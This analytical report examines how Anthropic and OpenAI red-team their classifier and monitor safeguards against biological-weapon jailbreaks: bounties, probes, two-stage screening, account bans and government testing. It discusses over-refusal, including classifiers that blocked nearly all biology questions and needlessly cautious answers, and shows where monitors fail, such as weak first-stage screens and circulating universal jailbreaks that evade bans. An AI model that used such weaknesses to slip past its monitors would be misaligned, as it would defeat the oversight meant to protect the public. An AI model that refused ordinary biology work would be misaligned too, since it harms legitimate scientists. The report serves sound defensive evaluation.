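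This suggests that the jailbreak had badly damaged the model's answers. But with only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Technical problems also complicated the trial, and Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day to compensate. Anthropic says the result should not be assumed to hold for every jailbreak. The later finding that more capable models lose less of their ability under a jailbreak is another reason for caution.

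### The later bounties

While preparing to release Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran another private bounty, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated, unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). Participants from the first bounty and new applicants took part, and the programme closed on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Opus 4.

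Anthropic published far less about this round than about the first. In its safeguards report, it said that the bounty and other red teaming had found several ways to extract relevant information. Most of this information was much poorer than an unguarded model would give, though the quality varied, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all the weaknesses. It did not publish the number of testers, the hours they spent or the share of questions they answered, so outsiders cannot compare this result with the earlier ones.

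The bounty then became permanent. Testers now receive eight questions about biological weapons and free access to a test version of the model. In February 2026 Anthropic reported an average of more than 100 active testers a month since May 2025 and a top reward of $45,000, three times the original amount. Anthropic trains its safeguards on the testers' attempts and generally runs a separate bounty before any major change to the classifiers. HackerOne also supported the human red teaming of the redesign in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Jailbreaks for cyberattacks have a separate reporting programme.

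Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires every participant to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Participants may say that they took part, but they need permission to reveal the questions or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. This secrecy keeps jailbreaks that still work away from people who would misuse them. It also prevents outsiders from learning how often a hundred testers a month find a universal jailbreak.

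## Rebuilding the classifiers after red teaming

In January 2026 Anthropic published a redesign of its classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year. Further testing of the first design had shown that an answer can look harmless when judged apart from its conversation, and the redesign began with this problem. The reply "yes, twice a day" may be sound or dangerous advice, depending on the question. The first design checked inputs and outputs separately, so neither classifier had both the question and the answer.

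More training examples could not fully fix a classifier that sees only the answer, because the same answer can be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another. The classifier has to give it the same score in both, so it must either block the harmless one or allow the harmful one. The researchers therefore changed what the classifier received as input.

The researchers also measured how much the attacks damaged the model's answers. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA science questions. Under one attack it scored 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and under another 49%. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers more than the average loss reassured them, because it suggested that someone could find an attack that damaged the answers even less.

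### Judging the whole exchange

The first fix was the exchange classifier. It starts by evaluating the request alone, as the input classifier did. As the model writes, it evaluates each new batch of tokens together with all the text before it. The system stores its earlier computations on the conversation, so it does not reprocess the whole text for every batch.

The researchers extended their existing input classifier to read the model's answer as well as the request, and removed the separate output classifier. This required no new training method. They expected the change to help detect harmful requests as well as harmful answers, because some requests that look harmless at first can be recognised as harmful once the model starts to respond.

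The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair because it used a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku to read answers as well as prompts, whereas the old output classifier was a small model. The researchers had increased both the size of the model checking the answers and the context it received, so the red teaming could not separate the effects of the two changes.

### Screening in two stages

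The second repair dealt with the cost. A cheap classifier screens every exchange and sends the doubtful ones to a stronger classifier, which makes the decision. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, give the cost per exchange as

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the screen, *c*₂ is the cost of the stronger classifier, and *f* is the fraction of harmless exchanges that the screen sends on. Harmful exchanges are so rare in ordinary traffic that the formula ignores them.

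Suppose a service handles a million exchanges a day and its strong classifier uses one unit of computation on each. These numbers are invented:

| Arrangement | Units for the screen | Units for the strong classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong classifier reads everything | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Screen costs 0.2 units and sends on 10% | 200,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Screen costs 0.001 units and sends on 5% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 51,000 |

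In the middle row, the screen accounts for two thirds of the compute because it runs on every exchange, even though it uses only a fifth as much per exchange as the strong classifier. A better strong classifier would save little in that row. The large saving in the last row comes mostly from a screen that uses almost no compute.

A two-stage system can also use an oversensitive classifier as its first screen. If a single classifier flagged 10% of traffic, the service would refuse 10% of its users' requests. If the first of two classifiers flags 10%, the system does some extra computation, and the user notices nothing unless the second classifier flags the request too.

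The weakness is that the strong classifier never sees exchanges the screen fails to flag. If the screen flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the strong classifier catches 95% of those, the pair catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker may find the weak first stage easier to fool than the strong second one, in which case good results on stored examples would mean little. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a screen set to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red teaming. That setting protects against attacks that resemble those examples but is less certain to stop new ones.

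The researchers screened traffic with a model about a third the size of the second-stage model, and it sent about 10% of traffic on to the second stage. The two stages together used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Most of that saving came from a newer second-stage model and more efficient software. The researchers attribute a threefold saving to the updated second stage alone, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the screening.

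### Probes on the model's own activations

The small screening model still accounted for about 77% of the two-stage system's cost. The third repair replaced it with a linear probe.

As a language model processes a token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The guarded model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the weighted sum and the conversion to a probability. In the paper's example, which uses an open Google model, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

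Like the first output classifier, the probe must score every token but learns from only one label per text. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.

The researchers made two changes. They averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd token could not raise an alarm by itself. They then let the tokens with high scores count for more in training. If *z*ₜ is the averaged score at token *t*, its weight is

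*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(*z* / τ)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and τ controls how strongly the high scores dominate. The researchers set τ to 1. A token with a score of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as a token with a score of −4. The probe can therefore treat the harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, but it pays heavily for a confident alarm in an exchange that stays harmless to the end. This worked better than the blended score that Anthropic had used to train its first output classifier.

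The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red teamers whose work they had never used for training. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, which was better than the small screening model and almost as good as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's score worked better than either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same data they used to evaluate it, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

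In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier. The system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's and 45% on the classifier's. The earlier screen used a third of a unit of compute per exchange and sent on 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.43 units. The new screen uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, for a total of 0.055 units. The calculated reduction is about eightfold, close to the saving the researchers report.

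Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker can influence a model's words more easily than its internal activations. The claim is plausible, but the stored exchanges are weak evidence for it, since the people who wrote them were not attacking the probe.

Google DeepMind has had mixed results with probes for cyberattack requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that a probe backed by a language model made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. But a probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts. A probe with a moving average, which is closer to Anthropic's design, missed under 2% of them but wrongly flagged 13.6%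 of harmless long prompts. Other designs reduced both error rates. None of the methods did much against attackers who adapted to them, and Kramár and colleagues cite other work suggesting that this may be impossible to fix.

Newer probes may need less help from a second classifier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that keeps a running memory of the conversation and learns from labels on short stretches of text instead of whole exchanges. It caught 93.1% of harmful stretches, against 72.7% for a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers at Reflection AI set the thresholds to flag up to 5% of difficult harmless conversations, far more than a general assistant could refuse. When they replayed recorded attacks, the attacks' estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but recorded attacks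 cannot adapt to a new defence.

### Refusals and computing cost

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems, including a rebuilt version of the earlier design with its separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Per million requests | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 730 | 100 |
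| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% | 360 | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 500 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals over the same model without classifiers. The 0.05% is the share of requests that the final system flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a trial that ran the classifiers in the background. Compared with the rebuilt version of the earlier design, the drop is about a third.

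The final system also refuses more often than the two versions before it, and about 39% more often than the two-stage system. Its refusal rate is still low, but the stricter setting may partly explain why it did better in red teaming.

The refusal rate also depends on how broad the rules are, as it did with the first classifiers. Anthropic released a later model, Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions passed to the less capable model by about 85%.

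The saving in computation is easier to believe. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus is the larger model, so any classifier would add a smaller percentage to it. The table's figures avoid this problem because they compare the classifiers with each other, and they show the final system using about a twenty-ninth as much computation as the earlier design.

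### Red-teaming the four versions

Anthropic tested each version through its bug bounty. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about CBRN weapons, and the pass mark was again half the score of a model without safeguards. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

They then divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries testers had sent. The paper estimates from usage logs that testers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, but it gives no comparable totals for the other three and no number of participants for any of them, so the systems can't be compared by successes per hour.

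| System | Model it guarded | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the separate classifiers got passing answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four. One attack on the exchange classifier also got passing answers to all eight, after 100 hours. No attack from the bounty did so against the two later systems.

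The one vulnerability found in the final system took 30 hours to discover, which the researchers note is the longest minimum time for any version. This is weak evidence that the final system is harder to break, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery even if the two systems are equally secure. The researchers also warn that every measure except the rate per query depends strongly on how much testing a system received.

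When Anthropic says that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the final system, it counts only attacks that got answers to all eight questions. The one vulnerability testers found must have yielded answers to six or seven, so it would count as universal under the paper's definition, which requires only a majority of the questions.

### From fewer successes to a stronger system

The number of vulnerabilities per query fell by almost three quarters from the first version, which used separate classifiers, to the final system, but both rates are based on very few vulnerabilities. The two systems had 14 in total over 893,000 queries, 22% of which went to the final system. If the systems had been equally strong and the vulnerabilities had been spread at random over the queries, there would still have been about a 15% chance of the final system having one or none. The evidence that the final system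 is stronger than the exchange classifier is weaker still, since the exchange classifier had two vulnerabilities and the final system had one.

The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are grouped together, since all of them judge the whole exchange. They received 59% of all queries but had only 8 of the 21 vulnerabilities. If the redesign had made no difference, a share that low would occur by chance about 4% or 5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence for the central repair, but it can't be used to rank the three newer versions. The 4% or 5% estimate also depends on the successes being independent, and testers who refine one idea may produce several related ones.

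The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. On the final system, testers sent about 114 per hour, which suggests that many were using scripts. Someone who sends a thousand small variations of an ineffective attack makes the system look stronger by this measure without having tested it much. Anthropic may have accidentally encouraged this by replacing limited credits with free access to the model before testing the two-stage system, so testers no longer had to ration their queries.

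At the same time, Anthropic raised the programme's top reward to $35,000 and paid 5% more for each answer with at least three quarters of the detail an unguarded model would give. It moved money from partial successes to universal ones. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old ones with their grading rubrics, which the researchers say improved the quality of submissions.

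Some of these changes should have made successes more likely. Testers of the later systems had better practice material and a larger prize, and many had probably attacked earlier classifiers too. If the success rate fell anyway, the classifiers could have improved more than the figures suggest. But if the new questions were harder, they could have made successes less likely. The 2024 bounty had already shown how much the choice of questions matters, and the paper does not say how the old and new ones compare.

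The reward may also be a weaker incentive than its size suggests. Anthropic estimated in its May 2025 safeguards report that a top payment of $26,000 would be worth $520 an hour to a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak. Only testers who succeed would earn that rate. One full payment of $35,000 spread over the 1,736 hours of work on the final system would come to about $20 an hour, leaving aside smaller payments. As a system becomes harder to break, the best testers may decide they can earn more elsewhere. The number of successes would then fall further because fewer skilled testers were trying, even if the classifiers stayed the same.

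The four versions guarded three different models. The researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much, because their earlier work found that the system's resistance to attack depended most on the classifiers. That is reasonable for blocking but less clear for grading, which depends on how good an answer the model can still give under attack, because the models differed in ability.

The skill of the testers probably matters most. Bounty participants sent 569,000 queries to the two-stage system without finding a jailbreak that answered every question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its bounty and outside testers had found jailbreaks since May 2025, and that repairs had taken longer than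 hoped. It said it had fixed all but the most recent and knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation.

On 19 October 2026 Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared the system with the bounties Anthropic had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had lasted weeks or months. Both faced the same classifiers, so the lower human results reflected the limits of the testers.

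An automated attacker could also allow a fairer comparison between versions than a bounty can. A developer can give it the same questions and computing budget against each version, and start it each time with no memory of the previous one. It would still miss some attacks, and a developer who fixes only what it finds could end up with classifiers that resist it better than they resist people. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a similar warning about relying only on synthetic tests and recommends regular human red teaming alongside them.

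## OpenAI's tests of its biological safeguards

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company treated the model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so, but it turned on the safeguards for that level as a precaution. It has since given the same rating to GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra and, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), to both of the GPT-6.2 models it released in November 2026.

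Anthropic's published results come mostly from bounties. OpenAI's come mostly from experts it recruited and from outside testing firms.

### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's safeguards are based on a written policy that sorts biological content into categories. "Weaponization" means help with almost no legitimate use. "High-risk dual-use biology" means practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying an agent that can reproduce itself. A vaccine researcher might also need this kind of help. "Low-risk dual-use biology" means general explanations that would not enable anyone to do an experiment. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics.

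A two-tier monitor checks the conversation separately from the model. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, the system passes it to a reasoning model, which works through the problem in writing before it assigns the answer to a category of the policy. The system blocks forbidden answers. The monitor checks all of the agent's traffic, including users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools, and the final answer.

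Anthropic also screens traffic in two stages, but its first stage checks for harm, whereas OpenAI's checks only whether the topic is biology. Identifying the topic is easier than judging harm, and a topic check is probably harder to fool, since a dangerous question can be made to look innocent more easily than it can be made to look unrelated to biology. The drawback is that the second stage, which uses more compute, also has to read every ordinary conversation about biology.

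### How the misses of the two tiers combine

OpenAI published recall and precision for each tier. Recall is the share of target content that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged content that is target content.

| Tier | What it has to detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology among all conversations | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Forbidden help among biology conversations | 83.8% | 64.7% |

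Suppose 1,000 exchanges contain forbidden biological help. The topic classifier flags 960 of them and misses 40. The reasoning monitor then catches 83.8% of the 960, or about 804, and misses 156. So 196 get through, nearly one in five. A perfect topic classifier would reduce that number only to 162, while a perfect reasoning monitor would reduce it to 40.

This is an illustration, not an estimate of how often the deployed system fails, because OpenAI measured the two tiers on different material. It tested the topic classifier on content resembling everyday traffic. It tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately hard set, labelled by biology experts, that included borderline cases and jailbreaks an earlier version had missed. Recall on typical harmful requests may therefore be higher than 83.8%. The system also checks each turn of a conversation at several points, so it may catch in the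 answer what it missed in the request. But attackers who disguise their subject could push the topic classifier's recall well below 96%.

As in Anthropic's two-stage system, a false positive in the first tier only adds some computation, but one from the reasoning monitor blocks a harmless answer. In the test, 35% of the items the monitor flagged did not belong in the forbidden categories. That share would differ in ordinary traffic, where harmful requests are rarer but harmless ones are also easier to recognise. OpenAI says it chose high recall knowing that the monitor would sometimes block safe uses.

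The monitor only has to catch the unsafe answers that the model gives despite its training. On difficult prompts from expert red teamers, ChatGPT agent gave a safe response 87.9% of the time without the monitor. If the monitor caught 80% of the unsafe answers to the other 12.1%, about 2.4% of the prompts would succeed. The real figure would be higher if prompts that get unsafe answers from the model also tend to get past the monitor, or if an attacker had found a failure pattern and could write every prompt to fit it.

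### Expert red teaming of ChatGPT agent

For its main test before release, OpenAI recruited 16 people from its network of outside red teamers. All had a PhD relevant to biosafety and had tested OpenAI's biological safeguards before. They used a pre-release version of the product through its web interface, with browsing and other tools available and early versions of the monitor running. Each chose a scoring rubric based on one of the routes to a weapon that OpenAI considered plausible, and tried to score as high as possible on it.

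The testers filed 110 reports of conversations they considered unsafe. They filed another 69 about conversations they thought were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been needlessly cautious. Of the 179 reports, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI resolved each of the 16 by changing the moderation, changing the product, or deciding on review that its policy allowed the content.

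If OpenAI repaired 15 of the 16, the testers had found many real failures, but if it repaired two, the rubrics had mostly flagged acceptable answers. OpenAI did not publish how many it repaired, the thresholds, or how long the testers worked, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. The result does show that experts could still find content that worried OpenAI late in development.

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for another 40 hours over two weeks. It found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which defeated some of the layers but not all. FAR.AI concluded that the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. British government testers, who had deeper access,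 found seven universal attacks on early versions.

OpenAI also tested whether the guarded ChatGPT agent helped novices. Most of the evidence came from contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Participants took two 60-minute quizzes about making two biological agents. They took one quiz with only search engines and similar resources, and the other with ChatGPT agent as well. On one quiz, the average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On the other, the averages were 37.8% and 36.9%.

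OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect (at least 0.6 standard deviations) and found no sign of one, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. If the groups are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference on the first quiz runs from about 3 points worse with the agent to 15 points better. The format is a bigger limitation, because OpenAI says a malicious user would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months, and an hour-long quiz can reveal little about what that user would gain. OpenAI nevertheless cited the trial as evidence that users could not piece together dangerous knowledge from many small answers, and did so again when it released GPT-5.

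### Expert red teaming of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with the same monitor models as safeguards and, according to the GPT-5 system card, did not test them again. But a monitor's recall depends partly on the answers it reads, and GPT-5 had been newly trained to give partial, high-level answers where earlier models would have refused. Only a new test could have shown whether the monitors judged such answers as accurately as those of ChatGPT agent.

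OpenAI ran three new expert campaigns on biological weapons, all with a prototype of the monitor active. In one, people who held or were working towards PhDs compared responses from GPT-5 and the older o3 model, and judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time. In another, testers tried to extract the most complete answers they could to ten rubrics. The two models' scores were fairly similar, though o3 often revealed slightly more.

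The third campaign was the most targeted. OpenAI hired 19 people with PhDs in biology to look for jailbreaks in the API, the interface other companies use to build the model into their software. About half had long experience attacking OpenAI's models, and the others specialized in computational biology. They worked for ten days, about 380 hours in all, and shared their discoveries in a group chat, which made them more like a determined group of attackers than competitors in a bounty program.

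The testers reported 46 possible jailbreaks, about one for every eight hours of work. Most of the reports contained some forbidden content, but OpenAI judged that only three contained specific, actionable information of practical use for a weapon. It said the monitor would have blocked those three.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI models, supplied a larger sample. Its participants made 28,367 attempts on the ten rubrics and produced 277 high-quality reports, a success rate of 0.98%. OpenAI sorted the reports into six groups by type of jailbreak and reviewed ten from each. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60 and that the other two met the grading rubrics without being really harmful.

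The monitor caught all 58 genuine cases, compared with 83.8% in OpenAI's own test. The results don't conflict, because OpenAI's test included attacks chosen for having beaten an earlier monitor, while the contest reports described attacks that had succeeded against the model. A monitor that missed 5% of such cases would still catch 58 in a row about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't prove that the monitor is nearly perfect. In both campaigns, OpenAI judged what the monitor would have done with finished attacks, whereas an attacker whose answer the monitor had just blocked would have changed the attack and tried again.

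FAR.AI returned for 80 hours of testing on the API. It found several partial vulnerabilities and one possible way past the whole system, though that attack made the answers much worse. OpenAI released GPT-5 with some of these weaknesses unfixed and said it would strengthen the system after the release.

### The biology bounties

OpenAI opened a public bounty on the day it released ChatGPT agent, and later ran others for newer models. People apply or receive an invitation, and OpenAI selects the participants. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions from a new conversation. It offered $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several different prompts.

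| Opened | Model | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Ten | $25,000 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Ten | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Five | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and later models | A predefined challenge | $50,000 |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) added the requirement that a prompt work without triggering moderation to win the main prize. This made the contest harder but more realistic, since OpenAI relies on moderation alerts to find and ban attackers.

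OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept that condition but reduced the number of questions from ten to five. If the questions are equally hard, a prompt is more likely to succeed on all five than on all ten. For example, a prompt with an independent 90% chance of success on each question would succeed on all ten about 35% of the time and on all five about 59% of the time. The program covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application.

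Under these rules, a prompt that got the model to answer nine of ten questions would miss the main prize, although it could be very useful to an attacker. OpenAI may pay smaller awards for partial successes at its discretion, but testers can't know in advance how much they would get. Anthropic's first bounty, by contrast, paid more for each additional question a jailbreak got the model to answer, which gave people a reason to submit incomplete jailbreaks that the company could learn from.

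On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, more than the $45,000 that Anthropic had reported in February. The new reward also covered GPT-5.5, whose original contest had closed to applicants in June. This may mean that nobody had won the first prize, but OpenAI could equally have been willing to pay for a second universal jailbreak.

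### Banning accounts when a block fails

Users can try again after an answer is blocked, so OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that a user is seeking help with a biological weapon. Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, can ban the user's account, and OpenAI may inform the police in extreme cases. OpenAI also tries to detect banned users who return under another name.

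The worked example above shows why this helps. The monitor in that example blocks about four forbidden answers for each one it misses, so someone who kept trying until they had ten would set off about 41 blocks. If OpenAI banned the account after five blocks, that person would on average have obtained only one answer. In the Gray Swan contest, the system blocked testers about once every four messages, so an account used this way should be easy to notice.

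Account bans are most useful against trial and error, and much weaker against a universal jailbreak that circulates publicly. Developing such a jailbreak will probably set off many alarms, but a person who copies it from a website skips that step. Because the prompt works nearly every time, it sets off few blocks, so its user may never reach the point at which OpenAI would ban the account. OpenAI has a separate team to repair jailbreaks that it finds through social media, the bounty and its own traffic.

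OpenAI tested the banning process on two days of traffic from the ChatGPT agent red teamers. The system flagged every tester active in those two days for human review, and staff banned them all. The test shows that the process can catch people who attack the model heavily. The card does not report how many ordinary biologists the same process would have flagged, or how it would handle an attacker who spread the work over many accounts.

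Enforcement is harder in the API, where OpenAI's customer is a developer whose software may serve thousands of people. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each of their users. OpenAI can then ban one person without cutting off the developer's other users, or hold back answers to a flagged user until the monitor has finished checking them. OpenAI has agreed not to keep the model's answers for some business customers. It still screens these answers as the model produces them, but it has fewer records to review when it investigates an account later.

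By September 2026, OpenAI had measures short of banning an account. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it can watch an account more closely or switch it to a stricter setting in which the model refuses a wider range of dual-use requests. It can also invite the user to apply for a programme that gives vetted organisations more access for legitimate research. OpenAI concedes that acting against accounts is "a coarse tool" in a field where good and bad uses look alike.

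### Changes up to GPT-6 Astra

The monitor for GPT-6 Astra still has two tiers, but OpenAI has added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, as Anthropic's probes do. These classifiers help select conversations for the reasoning monitor. In higher-risk uses, they can also pause an answer as the model writes it, while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the layers are less likely to fail on the same requests.

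The model itself has become much harder to jailbreak. On a fixed set of severe biological requests written by automated attackers, Astra refused 98.2% with no classifiers running, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap exaggerates the improvement, because the attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise attacks it had been trained on.

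A test by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that studies biological risks, gave less favourable results. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio's refusal rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because the two organisations tested different requests and may differ on which ones should be refused.

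Automated attackers now also do much of the searching. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks, or about 80 years on one chip. For Astra, it reported 200,000 hours for one part of the work, not counting the computation used by the attacking models. More hours don't necessarily mean a better search, and OpenAI says its newer attackers find more with the same computation. In many internal tests, OpenAI also gave the attacker the model's private reasoning and the text of the safeguard policies, which an outsider would not have.

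Four private firms also tested Astra's safeguards. OpenAI gave them an interface that showed which stage of the system had blocked each attempt. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked content that the policies forbid and left the model able to do the task well. None of the firms found one. Their failure is stronger evidence than a failure by ordinary users would be, because they had this extra feedback, but OpenAI did not publish how many hours they worked or the exact threshold for counting a jailbreak.

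### Unpublished results and repairs

OpenAI describes the safeguards chapters of its cards as public summaries of a longer internal report. It withholds the rest partly because some details could help attackers. This is a good reason to keep successful prompts secret, and probably also the monitor's exact decision rules. It is a weaker reason to leave out how many of the 16 serious reports on ChatGPT agent led to a fix, or how often the monitor blocks harmless biology questions in ordinary traffic. An attacker would learn very little from such numbers, but outsiders could use them to judge how well the safeguards work and how much they hinder scientists.

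The GPT-5 card has a similar gap. OpenAI wrote that its section on remaining risks outlined any unaddressed vulnerabilities. But that section describes broad kinds of risk, such as unclear policy boundaries and the difficulty of telling developers from their users, so a reader can't tell which of FAR.AI's findings were still unfixed at release. OpenAI was also still fixing a jailbreak from the UK's AI Security Institute that got past every layer. It argued that anyone developing that attack would have raised enough alarms to be banned.

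The 2025 cards contain little information about whether repairs held up against new attacks. The British government testers went through four rounds of attack and repair on early versions of the safeguards, but OpenAI had yet to give them the updated system when it published the ChatGPT agent card. In that card, OpenAI reports no retest of the repairs that followed the 16 serious reports from expert red teamers. OpenAI has since become more explicit about retesting. In the GPT-5.6 card, it says that it reproduces reported jailbreaks, repairs the weakness and tests again. For Astra, it reran known jailbreaks and found no material regressions. It then tried systematic variations of established attacks, which better test whether a repair covers a whole pattern. In the cyberattack tests, none of these variations produced a working exploit on OpenAI's benchmark, but OpenAI gives no corresponding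 figure for biology.

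## Government testers with inside access

The British government testers who attacked ChatGPT agent came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Both measure what new models can do and attack the models' safeguards with help from the developers, who take part voluntarily. When NIST signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, it planned to collaborate closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to both companies. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a May 2026 partnership with Microsoft that also covers safeguard testing.

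On 12 September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of this work. The institutes' own accounts are much shorter. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the testing as a way to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers secure their systems. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies for details. Most of what the public knows about the findings therefore comes from the companies being tested, which chose what to publish.

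### What each kind of access adds

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what the institutes' testers gained from inside access to guarded models. They saw much more than an ordinary user attacking such a model, who sees only whether it answers.

Anthropic gave government testers versions of its models with every level of protection, from none to the full set of safeguards. The testers could compare a jailbroken answer with one from an unprotected model to measure how much the jailbreak had reduced the answer's quality. They could also start with the unprotected models and work up to the stronger defences.

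The testers received several early versions of the classifiers before release, when Anthropic could still change the design and a weakness had not yet put anyone at risk. However, the released system may differ from these prototypes, so the test results can go out of date.

Anthropic also gave the testers documents on the design of its safeguards, their known weaknesses and its detailed content rules, including specific forbidden requests and the criteria for judging answers. With these, the testers did not have to search blindly. The rules also help determine whether a finding is a failure, which is not always obvious.

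Testers who can see classifier scores know which blocked attempts nearly succeeded. An ordinary user cannot distinguish a request that scores just above the blocking threshold from one that scores far above it, because the system blocks both. The scores also help the developer, since a group of near misses shows where a classifier is weak before anyone has got past it.

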